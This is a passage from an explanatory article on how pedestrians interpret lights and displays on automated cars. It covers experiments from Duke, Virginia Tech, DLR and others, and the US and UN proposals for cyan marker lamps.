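| Pulsing cyan pedestrian icon on the grille | 7.52 s | 8.7 |

Removing the driver changed the timing by only a hundredth of a second. The driver in the videos sat still, so the experiment didn't test the effect of gestures such as waving or nodding.

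The car's movement largely determined whether people crossed. They waited for the car to pass in 92% of trials when it kept its speed, and crossed in front of it in more than 90% when it yielded, whatever it looked like. The label and the roof sensors drew extra glances but did not speed anyone up, although 68% of participants said afterwards that a label was important to their decision.

With the icon, people decided about 1.1 seconds sooner, on average about half a second before the car stopped instead of just over half a second after. The car's movement therefore determined whether people crossed in front of it, and the icon shortened the time they took to be sure.

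In a 2016 test by Michael Clamann and colleagues at Duke University, most pedestrians ignored a large screen on a mock driverless van. The screen could show walk and don't-walk signals or the van's speed, so that people would see the number falling and know the van was braking. According to Nextgov's *Will Pedestrians Be Able to Tell What a Driverless Car Is About to Do?*, the team tested 35 displays and found that none differed significantly from having no display. Clamann called judging a vehicle by its approach one of people's "legacy behaviors" and expected them to keep doing it during the move to driverless cars.

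### Two signalling cars on a test road

Pedestrians in the Duke study had only one van to watch. *Allusion 2* (Rossi-Alvarez, Klauer and colleagues, 2023) used two cars at once on a closed test road in Virginia. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute ran the study with a grant from the US Department of Transportation, and Ford and Daimler each provided a car. Seat suits hid the drivers. Each car had a light bar that stayed steadily lit while the car was driving and flashed from the outer ends inwards while it was braking to a stop. Nobody told the participants what the patterns meant.

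The 40 participants, aged 18 to 65, met the cars in four situations:

- at a four-way stop, with one car turning right
- at a four-way stop, with the cars facing each other and driving straight through in turn
- at a spot between junctions, where one car waited at a stop sign while the other drove past, then turned left
- at a spot between junctions, which both cars reached at the same moment

In the last situation, both cars drove on without stopping according to the appendix, but the method description implies that they braked hard.

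Each participant experienced every situation three times, once with two white light bars, once with one white and one amber, and once with both switched off. For safety, they didn't cross but stepped into a box marked by four traffic cones on the pavement whenever they would have crossed, and out of it whenever they would not.

The lights did not significantly change how many people were willing to cross (p = 0.92), and neither did the situation (p = 0.16). People said in interviews that they had relied on the cars' speed and distance, and some on the cars' sound. Several did not want to trust an unfamiliar technology with their safety.

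Participants also said that watching two cars at once was hard, so they picked the one that seemed most dangerous, usually the nearest one in their path, and stopped trying to watch the other. This account relies on their memory, because the researchers filmed head movements but do not report how often participants looked at each car. It is still plausible, and it means that a signal on the second car may go unseen.

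Even the nearer car's light bar was often hard to use. People couldn't make it out from a distance, and in bright sun they couldn't see the white one until the car was almost in front of them and had been braking for some time. Two participants thought the patterns were the wrong way round, because a flashing light at a railway crossing means a train is coming. When the two cars showed different colours, some people thought the colours had different meanings.

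By the eleventh trial, 65% of participants could say what both patterns meant. They had seen the lights only seven or eight times by then, because the lights were off in a third of the trials. In an earlier study by the same team, which used three patterns, little more than half of participants ever learned what the patterns meant. Some participants said that once they understood the lights, they relied on them more and felt able to cross earlier.

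The way the researchers counted decisions could have hidden that change. Anyone who stepped into the box at least once during a trial counted as willing to cross, whether the cars were still approaching or had already gone. A light that made people set off a second sooner would not have affected this count. The Virginia result is good evidence that unexplained light bars don't lead people to cross when they would otherwise wait, but it provides little evidence about timing.

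Nine participants were police officers, who also looked at a parked car showing white, amber and teal lights. Almost all of them called the teal light green. A few worried that people would take a steady green light as permission to cross when it only meant that the car was driving. Others said an officer who didn't know about the lights might pull the car over, or that people might mistake it for an undercover police car.

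### Separating the light from the braking

*From Visions to Reality* (Lau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) varied a light signal and braking independently to measure what the light adds. At DLR, 43 participants walked across the road in front of a Mercedes van with a hidden driver. The van approached at 30 km/h from the right, so the pedestrian did not have right of way. It braked either early and gently, from 27.5 metres away, or late and harder, from 20 metres away, and always stopped 7.5 metres away. Its cyan light band was off, steady or pulsing. The pulse always began at 27.5 metres, so in the late-braking trials it came on before the van slowed. Participants wore ear muffs so they could not hear the electric motor change pitch.

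The participants knew the code, which was the same as in DLR's online videos, and had practised with it.

The team timed each start from the moment the van began to brake. By that measure, people set off sooner when it braked late, contrary to the researchers' prediction. But a van that brakes late first travels another 7.5 metres at full speed, which takes 0.9 seconds. The times in the table instead start when the van is 27.5 metres away. The speeds and distances follow from the published braking rates.

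| | Time until people set off | Van's speed at that moment | Van's distance at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early braking, no light | 3.06 s | 11 km/h | 10 m |
| Late braking, no light | 2.84 s | 11 km/h | 9 m |
| Early braking, pulsing light | 1.96 s | 18 km/h | 14 m |
| Late braking, pulsing light | 1.98 s | 19 km/h | 13 m |

Without a light, people waited until the van had slowed to about 11 km/h, however it braked. With the pulse, they set off about two seconds after the pulse began, again however the van braked. They seem to have timed their start by the light instead of the braking. In the late-braking trials with the pulse, seven people set off before the van had begun to slow.

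A trained pedestrian can therefore gain about a second from a light on a real car. But the instructions probably increased the effect, because the researchers asked participants to cross as soon as they recognised that the van would yield. Lau and colleagues cite a similar test with a real car, in which Faas and colleagues found that people felt safer with a display but did not set off significantly earlier.

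Feelings changed less consistently than timing. People felt safer while crossing with the pulse (6.01 out of 7) than with no light (5.21). Lau and colleagues write in their abstract that people also trusted the van more, but the increase over no light was not statistically significant. The van's behaviour felt less safe with the steady light (4.42) than with no light (4.88). The researchers suspect that people who had learned to expect a pulse were unsettled when it didn't come.

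A car's braking also affects pedestrians when the car has no display. In July and August 2026, researchers from the technical universities of Chemnitz and Berlin tested an automated shuttle on a campus in Chemnitz. The science news service idw's *How Should Automated Vehicles Interact with Pedestrians?* (2026) reports preliminary results from two studies, neither of which seems to have involved a light or screen. In the first, how the shuttle braked and where it stopped both substantially influenced how people perceived the encounter. In the second, people rated the encounter much the same whether they thought the shuttle was driving itself, had a human driver or was remotely controlled. If the final analysis confirms the second result, it weakens the case for marker lamps.

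### Cars from both sides

In *Pedestrian interaction with multiple highly automated vehicles*, Wilbrink and Oehl (2026) had 40 participants stand at the edge of a shared space in virtual reality. A signalling automated car approached from each side at 20 km/h, with two ordinary cars close behind it. Either both automated cars yielded, only one did, or neither did. The researchers had demonstrated the displays beforehand.

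The researchers compared a cyan light band around the car with graphics that a pedestrian would see through smart glasses. The graphics showed each car's path on the road and, once it braked, a white line where it would stop. The table shows the averages for trials in which both cars yielded.

| | No display | Light band | Smart glasses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time until people would cross | 13.9 s | 12.7 s | 11.5 s | 11.5 s |
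| Perceived safety (1 to 7) | 4.40 | 5.25 | 6.05 | 6.48 |
| Mental workload (0 to 20) | 9.5 | 7.2 | 4.6 | 4.4 |

With the light band, people decided to cross 1.2 seconds sooner than with no display, a gain similar to those from the icon in the Chinese videos and the pulse on the German van. The cars started 60 metres away and began braking at 20 metres, so they stopped about 12.7 seconds into the trial. People with the light band chose to cross just as the two cars stopped, while those with no display hesitated for another second or so. With the smart glasses, people chose to cross about a second before the cars stopped, probably because a line on the road shows where the car will come to rest and a pulse does not.

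The light band lowered mental workload only when both cars yielded. When one yielded and the other drove on, people still felt somewhat safer with the band than without it, but it no longer reduced their workload, while the smart glasses still did. Someone who sees a pulsing band on the left and a steady one on the right has to read both, remember which is which, and still check the car that isn't stopping.

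Two displays with different designs are even harder to interpret. Lyu and colleagues cite one of their own experiments, in which several automated cars had inconsistent displays. People found the messages less clear, took longer to decide and had to look more.

### The same light for pedestrians, cyclists and drivers

*eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence from busy streets. In its virtual-reality experiment, 40 people aged 21 to 30 each walked across a road, cycled past a junction and drove a car through one. In each role they met an automated car, with or without a blinking cyan light band. Some streets had no other people, some had bystanders who only added to the scene, and some had a cyclist or pedestrian who crossed the participant's path.

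| Average over all three roles | No light | Light band |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (−3 to 3) | 0.64 | 1.62 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 3.72 |
| Understanding of the car (1 to 5) | 3.11 | 3.93 |
| Mental demand (1 to 20) | 10.24 | 7.81 |

All four differences were significant, and the light helped about as much on the distracting streets as on the empty ones. This counts against the idea that displays work only in simple laboratory scenes. Colley and colleagues conclude that one design can serve all three groups.

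The results for participants' behaviour were more mixed. With the light, drivers entered the junction 1.3 seconds sooner, while cyclists took 1.4 seconds longer and spent more of their time looking at the automated cars. The light made no significant difference to when pedestrians stepped into the road, but a cyclist crossing their path delayed them by about four seconds.

The experiment's design explains some of this. The band began to blink only after the car had stopped completely, so it could not help anyone decide earlier, and some participants complained that it came too late. The ordinary cars in the far lane never stopped, so pedestrians also had to find a gap there, which the light could not indicate.

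The experiment also does not show that people understood the light without help. According to the method section, nobody explained the light, to test whether it was intuitive. But the instructions in the appendix told participants that the strip would blink when the car intended to let them cross. They also told pedestrians that one of the cars would stop for them, and one always did.

### When the car's movement isn't enough

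Pedestrians can get by without a display as long as the car's movement gives them an answer in time. In some situations it doesn't.

Braking is harder to see in a slow car because it has little speed to lose. Lau and colleagues cite an experiment in which people pressed a button when they noticed a car slowing down. They noticed sooner when the car had been travelling at 30 km/h than at 20 km/h, and when it started to brake early. A car that brakes gently from 20 km/h, at 0.7 m/s², is still travelling at 17.5 km/h a second later. Slow cars are also less dangerous, so a display on them would mostly save time and prevent awkward standoffs.

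Pedestrians can't tell from a stationary car whether it will stay stopped. In the DLR simulation, people probably spent the extra second in front of two stopped cars checking for this. In Virginia, the cars switched their lights from flashing to steady after standing still for three seconds, then pulled away at less than 0.5 m/s², which means they moved less than 25 centimetres in the first second and less than a metre in the first two. The lights would have warned someone who knew the code before any movement was visible. But participants still looked for movement, and a few suggested that the car should inch forward before setting off, as a human driver does. None of these experiments tested whether a display keeps people from stepping in front of a car that is about to leave.

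Displays may also help where the rules don't settle who goes first. In the experiment by Colley and colleagues, the light sped up drivers at a junction where three cars each had to give way to another. Pedestrians in a shared space often face the same uncertainty. The cyclists had right of way, so the light only gave them something else to look at.

When a car may be slowing for a queue, as in the second Leeds experiment, a display helps only if it shows whom the car is stopping for or where it will stop.

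### What this means for experiments with one car

As Colley and colleagues point out, most experiments have studied one pedestrian and one automated car. The participant watches the only car that matters, and its signal is the only one on the street. Such experiments can show that people are able to use a display. They can't show how much time it would save where other cars are coming, because a pedestrian has to be sure of every car before stepping out:

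time until the pedestrian can go = the longest of the times needed to judge each car

Suppose a pedestrian needs three seconds to judge a car by its movement and two seconds with a display, roughly as in the DLR test with the van. If two cars arrive together and both have displays that the pedestrian can read at a glance, they can go after two seconds. If only one has a display, they still need three seconds to judge the other by its movement, so the display saves no time. If both have displays but the pedestrian has to look at them in turn, they may need more than two seconds. These figures are only an illustration, but they suggest that one-car experiments overstate the time saved while most cars on the road have no display.

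A pedestrian can safely act on a correct signal from one car only after checking the other cars, and people in Virginia said they struggled to keep track of two.

The null results also have limits. Rossi-Alvarez and colleagues did not explain the lights to participants, the lights were hard to see in sunlight, and the study's measure ignored timing. People in the DLR experiments had learned the code first and gained about a second. Both sets of results can be true if a light saves time only for people who can see it and already know what it means. Pedestrians who meet their first automated car on a busy road are probably more like the participants in Virginia.

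## What cars on the road show and what regulators allow

The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, which ran the two-car test in Virginia, had already tried a light bar in ordinary traffic. In August 2017, the institute and Ford drove a Ford van around Arlington, Virginia, with the driver hidden in a suit shaped like a car seat. Pedestrians saw what looked like an empty driver's seat and a bar of white light at the top of the windscreen.

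### Why Ford chose light

The team rejected text because everyone on the street would have to understand the same language. It rejected symbols because, according to Ford, people have historically been poor at recognising them. Light seemed to avoid both problems, since road users already understand brake lights and indicators. The light bar had three signals.

| Signal | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Steady light | The van is driving itself |
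| Two lights moving from side to side | The van is about to yield |
| Rapid blinking | The van is about to pull away |

Later experiments partly support Ford's objection to symbols. Ford's three messages all describe the van. In the Dresden experiment, people struggled to understand icons that described a car but easily understood pedestrian-centred ones.

Lights don't require pedestrians to know a particular language, but pedestrians have to learn what the lights mean. Ford's bar was one of the light-based designs that did poorly in the first Delft survey.

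The van in Ford's trial covered about 1,800 miles in 150 hours, an average of 12 mph, so it spent much of its time in slow traffic or standing still. It signalled more than 1,650 times, or about once every five and a half minutes, while cameras around it filmed how people reacted. Video can show whether someone steps out or waits, but not what they think the light means. Ford announced the trial in September 2017, before the researchers had analysed the recordings, so the announcement described the method but gave no results for comprehension or crossing.

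Ford later reported a virtual-reality study in which people needed about two exposures to learn one signal and five to ten to learn all three. In the Virginia Tech team's earlier test with three patterns, little more than half of the participants ever learned them. Even by Ford's figures, a pedestrian who sees such a van once or twice would learn one signal at best, and it might not be the one that shows the van is about to pull away.

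### What companies have put on their cars

Companies that carried passengers chose very different displays. Drive.ai, a start-up that ran a shuttle service in Frisco, Texas, from 2018, put text panels on its orange vans. One message, "Waiting for you to cross", described what the van was doing and made clear that it was waiting for the pedestrian. Drive.ai's signs were among the four clearest designs in the first Delft survey. The service did not last, and Apple bought the company in 2019.

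Waymo's robotaxis have a display on the rooftop sensor dome. At first it showed the initials of a rider waiting at the kerb, so they could find the right car. Waymo later added icons for other road users, including one that shows pedestrians the car is yielding and one that warns cyclists that a passenger may be about to open a door.

The icons are harder to interpret than the initials, because a picture of a pedestrian could mean "I have seen you", "I am waiting for you" or "someone else is crossing". The door warning has a clearer purpose, because a cyclist approaching a stopped car can't tell from its movement that a door is about to open. It also doesn't invite anyone to step into the road, and a cyclist who misreads it will most likely pass the car as they would have done anyway.

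The robotaxi from Zoox, an Amazon company, can drive in either direction, so the lamps at each end change between white and red to show which way it is going. People don't need to learn a new code, because they already know that cars have white lamps on the front and red ones on the back. Like ordinary headlights, though, the lamps can't show a pedestrian whether the car will stop.

Mercedes-Benz used turquoise lamps with Drive Pilot, a system that lets the driver stop watching the road under certain conditions. The company tested the lamps in California and Nevada between 2023 and 2025 (Potter, *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*). Unlike a robotaxi, a Mercedes has someone in the driver's seat who may be reading or watching a film, and the lamps show people outside that this is allowed.

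Of these displays, only Drive.ai's text and Waymo's yielding icon address the pedestrian's main question, whether the car will wait. There is little published evidence on how pedestrians understand any of them. Very few of the papers Tran and colleagues reviewed deal with cars already in service. The Delft respondents rated how clear Drive.ai's signs seemed but weren't tested on whether they understood them. A robotaxi fleet's collision record can't show whether pedestrians understand the displays, because it mostly reflects how well the cars drive.

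### The cyan lamp proposed in the United States

The US government is starting with the simplest of these signals, cyan marker lamps. On 23 October 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, proposed changes that would allow automated cars to carry them. The changes would amend Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 108, which covers vehicle lamps and reflectors.

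NHTSA had planned to revise the standard since 2025, when it announced changes to several rules that assume a human driver. The new proposal would also apply some requirements for turn signals, hazard lights and headlight controls only to vehicles with manual controls. Marker lamps are therefore part of a package meant mainly to remove obstacles for cars without a steering wheel or pedals.

Potter gives the fullest account of how the lamps would work. A car could have one or two lamps on its front, rear and each side, for a total of four to eight. A single lamp at the front or rear would have to sit on the car's centreline, while a pair would have to be at the same height and evenly spaced. Each lamp would be at least 15 inches (38 cm) above the ground and visually separate from the car's other lights. All the lamps would burn steadily and switch on and off together.

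The lamps could be lit only while the automated system is driving and nobody is expected to watch the road, so steering or braking by a computer isn't enough. According to Dow (2026), in *NHTSA proposes cyan lights for robotaxis, following Mercedes/China*, the driver remains responsible throughout when using Tesla's Full Self-Driving, so the lamps would stay off. They would also stay off in an automated test car with a safety driver who has to watch the road.

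O'Neill (2026), in *The NHTSA Wants Custom Lights To Identify Driverless Cars*, says the lamps are on whenever the vehicle is operating. That would be true of a robotaxi that never needs a human to monitor it, but not of a car like the Mercedes, which switches between the two modes during a trip.

Manufacturers wouldn't have to fit the lamps, but those that did would have to follow the specification. Potter notes that they couldn't add more cyan lights along the body. Most of the experiments used cyan light bands, and this would rule out any that went beyond the permitted arrangement, including steady ones.

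The agency's main reason for the lamps is to help the police and other road users tell self-driving cars from those with human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Green-Blue Lights on the Road Could Soon Mean a Driverless Car* (2026). A common standard would also keep companies from each inventing their own markers, which could confuse or distract people.

According to Dow, a police officer, for example, may need to know that nobody is in the driver's seat. A rescue worker who finds the seat empty after a crash needs to know that there is no missing driver to look for.

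These are good reasons, but neither involves a pedestrian deciding whether to cross. EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (2026) reports that the agency has not quantified any safety benefit and says it has too little information to require the lamps. It expects them to add no regulatory costs because they would be optional.

The notice appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 26 October, with comments due by 25 November. According to Claims Journal, such proposals often take several months or more to become final.

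### What a steady lamp leaves open

A pedestrian who knows what the cyan lamps mean can tell that the car is driving itself and that nobody inside has to watch the road, but the lamps look the same whatever the car is about to do.

| What the car is doing | Marker lamps under the US proposal |
|---|---|
| Driving itself and keeping its speed | Steady cyan |
| Driving itself and braking for the pedestrian | Steady cyan |
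| Driving itself and braking for a queue further on | Steady cyan |
| Driving itself, stopped and about to pull away | Steady cyan |
| Steering itself while a driver has to watch the road | Off |
| Driving under a human driver's control | Off |
| Driving itself, from a maker that left out the lamps | None fitted |

Pedestrians need to tell apart the situations in the first four rows, and they would still have to rely on the car's motion to do so.

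The last row means that a dark car is harder to interpret than a lit one. As an illustration, suppose that 10 of every 100 cars on a street drive themselves and that half of those have lit marker lamps. A pedestrian who knows the code can be sure that the five lit cars are automated, but five of the 95 dark cars are also driving themselves. An optional lamp can therefore confirm that a car is automated, but its absence can't confirm that a human is driving. If the driver's seat looks empty behind a reflective windscreen, the absence of lamps doesn't help the pedestrian tell whether someone is driving.

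As Potter and EconoTimes describe it, the proposal sets no rules for text, symbols, or signals that a car is yielding or about to move. A carmaker that wanted to show STOPPING on the grille would have to rely on the existing standard. In *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves*, the American law professor Bryant Walker Smith quotes the standard's general rule that a new car may not have an additional lamp that "impairs the effectiveness of lighting equipment required by this standard". This rule would bar a panel that interfered with the brake lights, indicators or other required lamps, but it does not require that pedestrians understand the word.

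The purpose of eCFR's *Standard No. 108; Lamps, reflective devices, and associated equipment* also includes making vehicles conspicuous "so that their presence is perceived and their signals understood". Marker lamps clearly help people notice a vehicle, but it is less certain that pedestrians would understand the lamps, because few people in the Chemnitz car park connected the cyan light with automation.

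The agency's caution about benefits is consistent with the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, in which labeling the car as automated did not change when people crossed. A marker lamp could still reassure somebody who notices an empty driver's seat, since Faas and colleagues found that people who knew the car's driving mode understood why the driver was missing.

There is also a small risk that people will read too much into the lamps. The steady light in the DLR online study made people slightly more confident that the vehicle would stop, and the robot sign in Michigan made them more willing to cross, although both signals showed only the vehicle's mode. These effects may be weaker on a busy street, where people pay less attention to any one vehicle.

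The colour could add to this risk because people may see cyan as green, as most of the police officers in Virginia did with a teal lamp. The proposal's strict limits on hue would make the lamps look the same on every car that has them, but many people would still call that colour green.

The moment when the lamps switch on may be the riskiest. In the Leeds malfunction experiment, some people stepped out as soon as a light appeared, without checking that the car was slowing. If a driver handed over control to the car near a crossing, four to eight cyan lamps would light up at once, and someone at the kerb could mistake them for a message to pedestrians. Nobody seems to have tested this, and drivers probably hand over control mostly on motorways, where there are no pedestrians. Robotaxis, which are common in cities, would rarely switch their lamps on or off during a trip.

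### Keeping the colour for automated cars

To be useful, a marker lamp must appear only on cars that are driving themselves. In a Chinese shopping mall, Smith found turquoise lamps next to the headlights, along the bumpers and on the mirrors of cars from more than one manufacturer. These cars had only driver-support features, so a human still had to watch the road.

Smith worries about how police and pedestrians would interpret these lamps on the road. A police officer who sees a turquoise lamp and a person asleep inside the car needs to know whether that person should be awake. The officer can't tell from the lamp if some cars showing it are automated and others are not. Similarly, a pedestrian who has learned that turquoise means "no driver needed" may stop looking for a driver who is in control.

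His warning is mostly about what he saw in showrooms, because he had not noticed personal vehicles with turquoise lamps in use on public roads. He also thinks the public probably doesn't associate the colour with automated driving yet. Regulators may still be able to reserve it, and he urges them to look out for turquoise on new, imported and modified vehicles.

At least one Chinese company uses similar lamps on robotaxis that do drive themselves, though Smith did not know whether they stay lit when a human takes over. Potter says China is still studying how to identify cars with higher levels of automation. If Chinese manufacturers sell both kinds of car with lamps of the same colour before a rule takes effect, it will be harder to give that colour a single meaning later.

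### Standards and drafts outside the United States

The US proposal draws on J3134, the recommended practice in which SAE International describes its cyan lamp. The practice is voluntary, and companies can follow it only where vehicle lighting law allows, which is why Mercedes needed special permission for its lamps in California and Nevada. If NHTSA adopts its proposal, carmakers could fit the lamps nationwide without asking each state.

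The International Organization for Standardization gives guidance on other types of display in ISO/PAS 23735:2025, which covers the ergonomics of visual communication from automated vehicles to other road users. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full international standard. Like J3134, ISO/PAS 23735 is binding only if a regulator or customer adopts it.

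Many countries outside North America base their vehicle rules on United Nations regulations, and a UN working group is drafting one for marker lamps. The lighting experts' group GTB wrote a draft in September 2026. That draft, *ADS marker lamps* (2026), covers cars, buses, lorries, some light four-wheeled vehicles and trailers. It specifies a blue-green colour and separate brightness levels for day and night. The lamps would again be optional, and a provisional sentence in the draft would let countries ban them.

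Another proposal from the same month, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026), lists reasons for the lamps that include social acceptance, traffic management, enforcement and smooth passage for emergency vehicles. As in the United States, helping pedestrians decide when to cross isn't one of them. The table compares this proposal with the American one.

| | US proposal | UN working-group proposal |
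|---|---|---|
| Front and rear lamps | One or two at each end | Yes |
| Side lamps | One or two on each side | Optional |
| Light | Steady | Steady, but dimmer at night |
| While the car is indicating | All lamps stay on or off together | Lamp can go out on the side that is indicating |

The last row could cause trouble for a company that sells the same car in both markets. Switching off one marker lamp next to a flashing indicator makes the indicator easier to see, and a pedestrian about to cross a side road needs to see it. But the American proposal requires the lamps to switch on and off together. A manufacturer could avoid the conflict by mounting the marker lamps far enough from the indicators that none has to be switched off.

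Side lamps also matter because a pedestrian standing between parked cars, or beside a robotaxi that has stopped to let out a passenger, may see only an automated car's side. In Europe that person might not see a marker lamp unless the front or rear lamp is visible from a wide angle. Under the UN proposal, marker lamps would need the same visibility angles as indicators, which would partly make up for the missing side lamps.

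Both UN documents keep to a steady light that shows the car's mode. According to Smith, the UN's Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety had recommended more, namely that highly automated vehicles give other road users enough information about their "status and intention". A marker lamp shows the car's status, and the drafts leave its intention to be shown by its motion, indicators and brake lights. This fits Tran and colleagues' finding that the range of options narrows on the way from research to regulation.

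Symbols projected onto the road come under a different rule, UN Regulation No. 149 on headlamps, which deals with projections that help the driver, such as a warning of a slippery road. A Mercedes-Benz concept car projected a zebra crossing for pedestrians instead, and a regulator would have to decide who is responsible if a second car drives through such a crossing.
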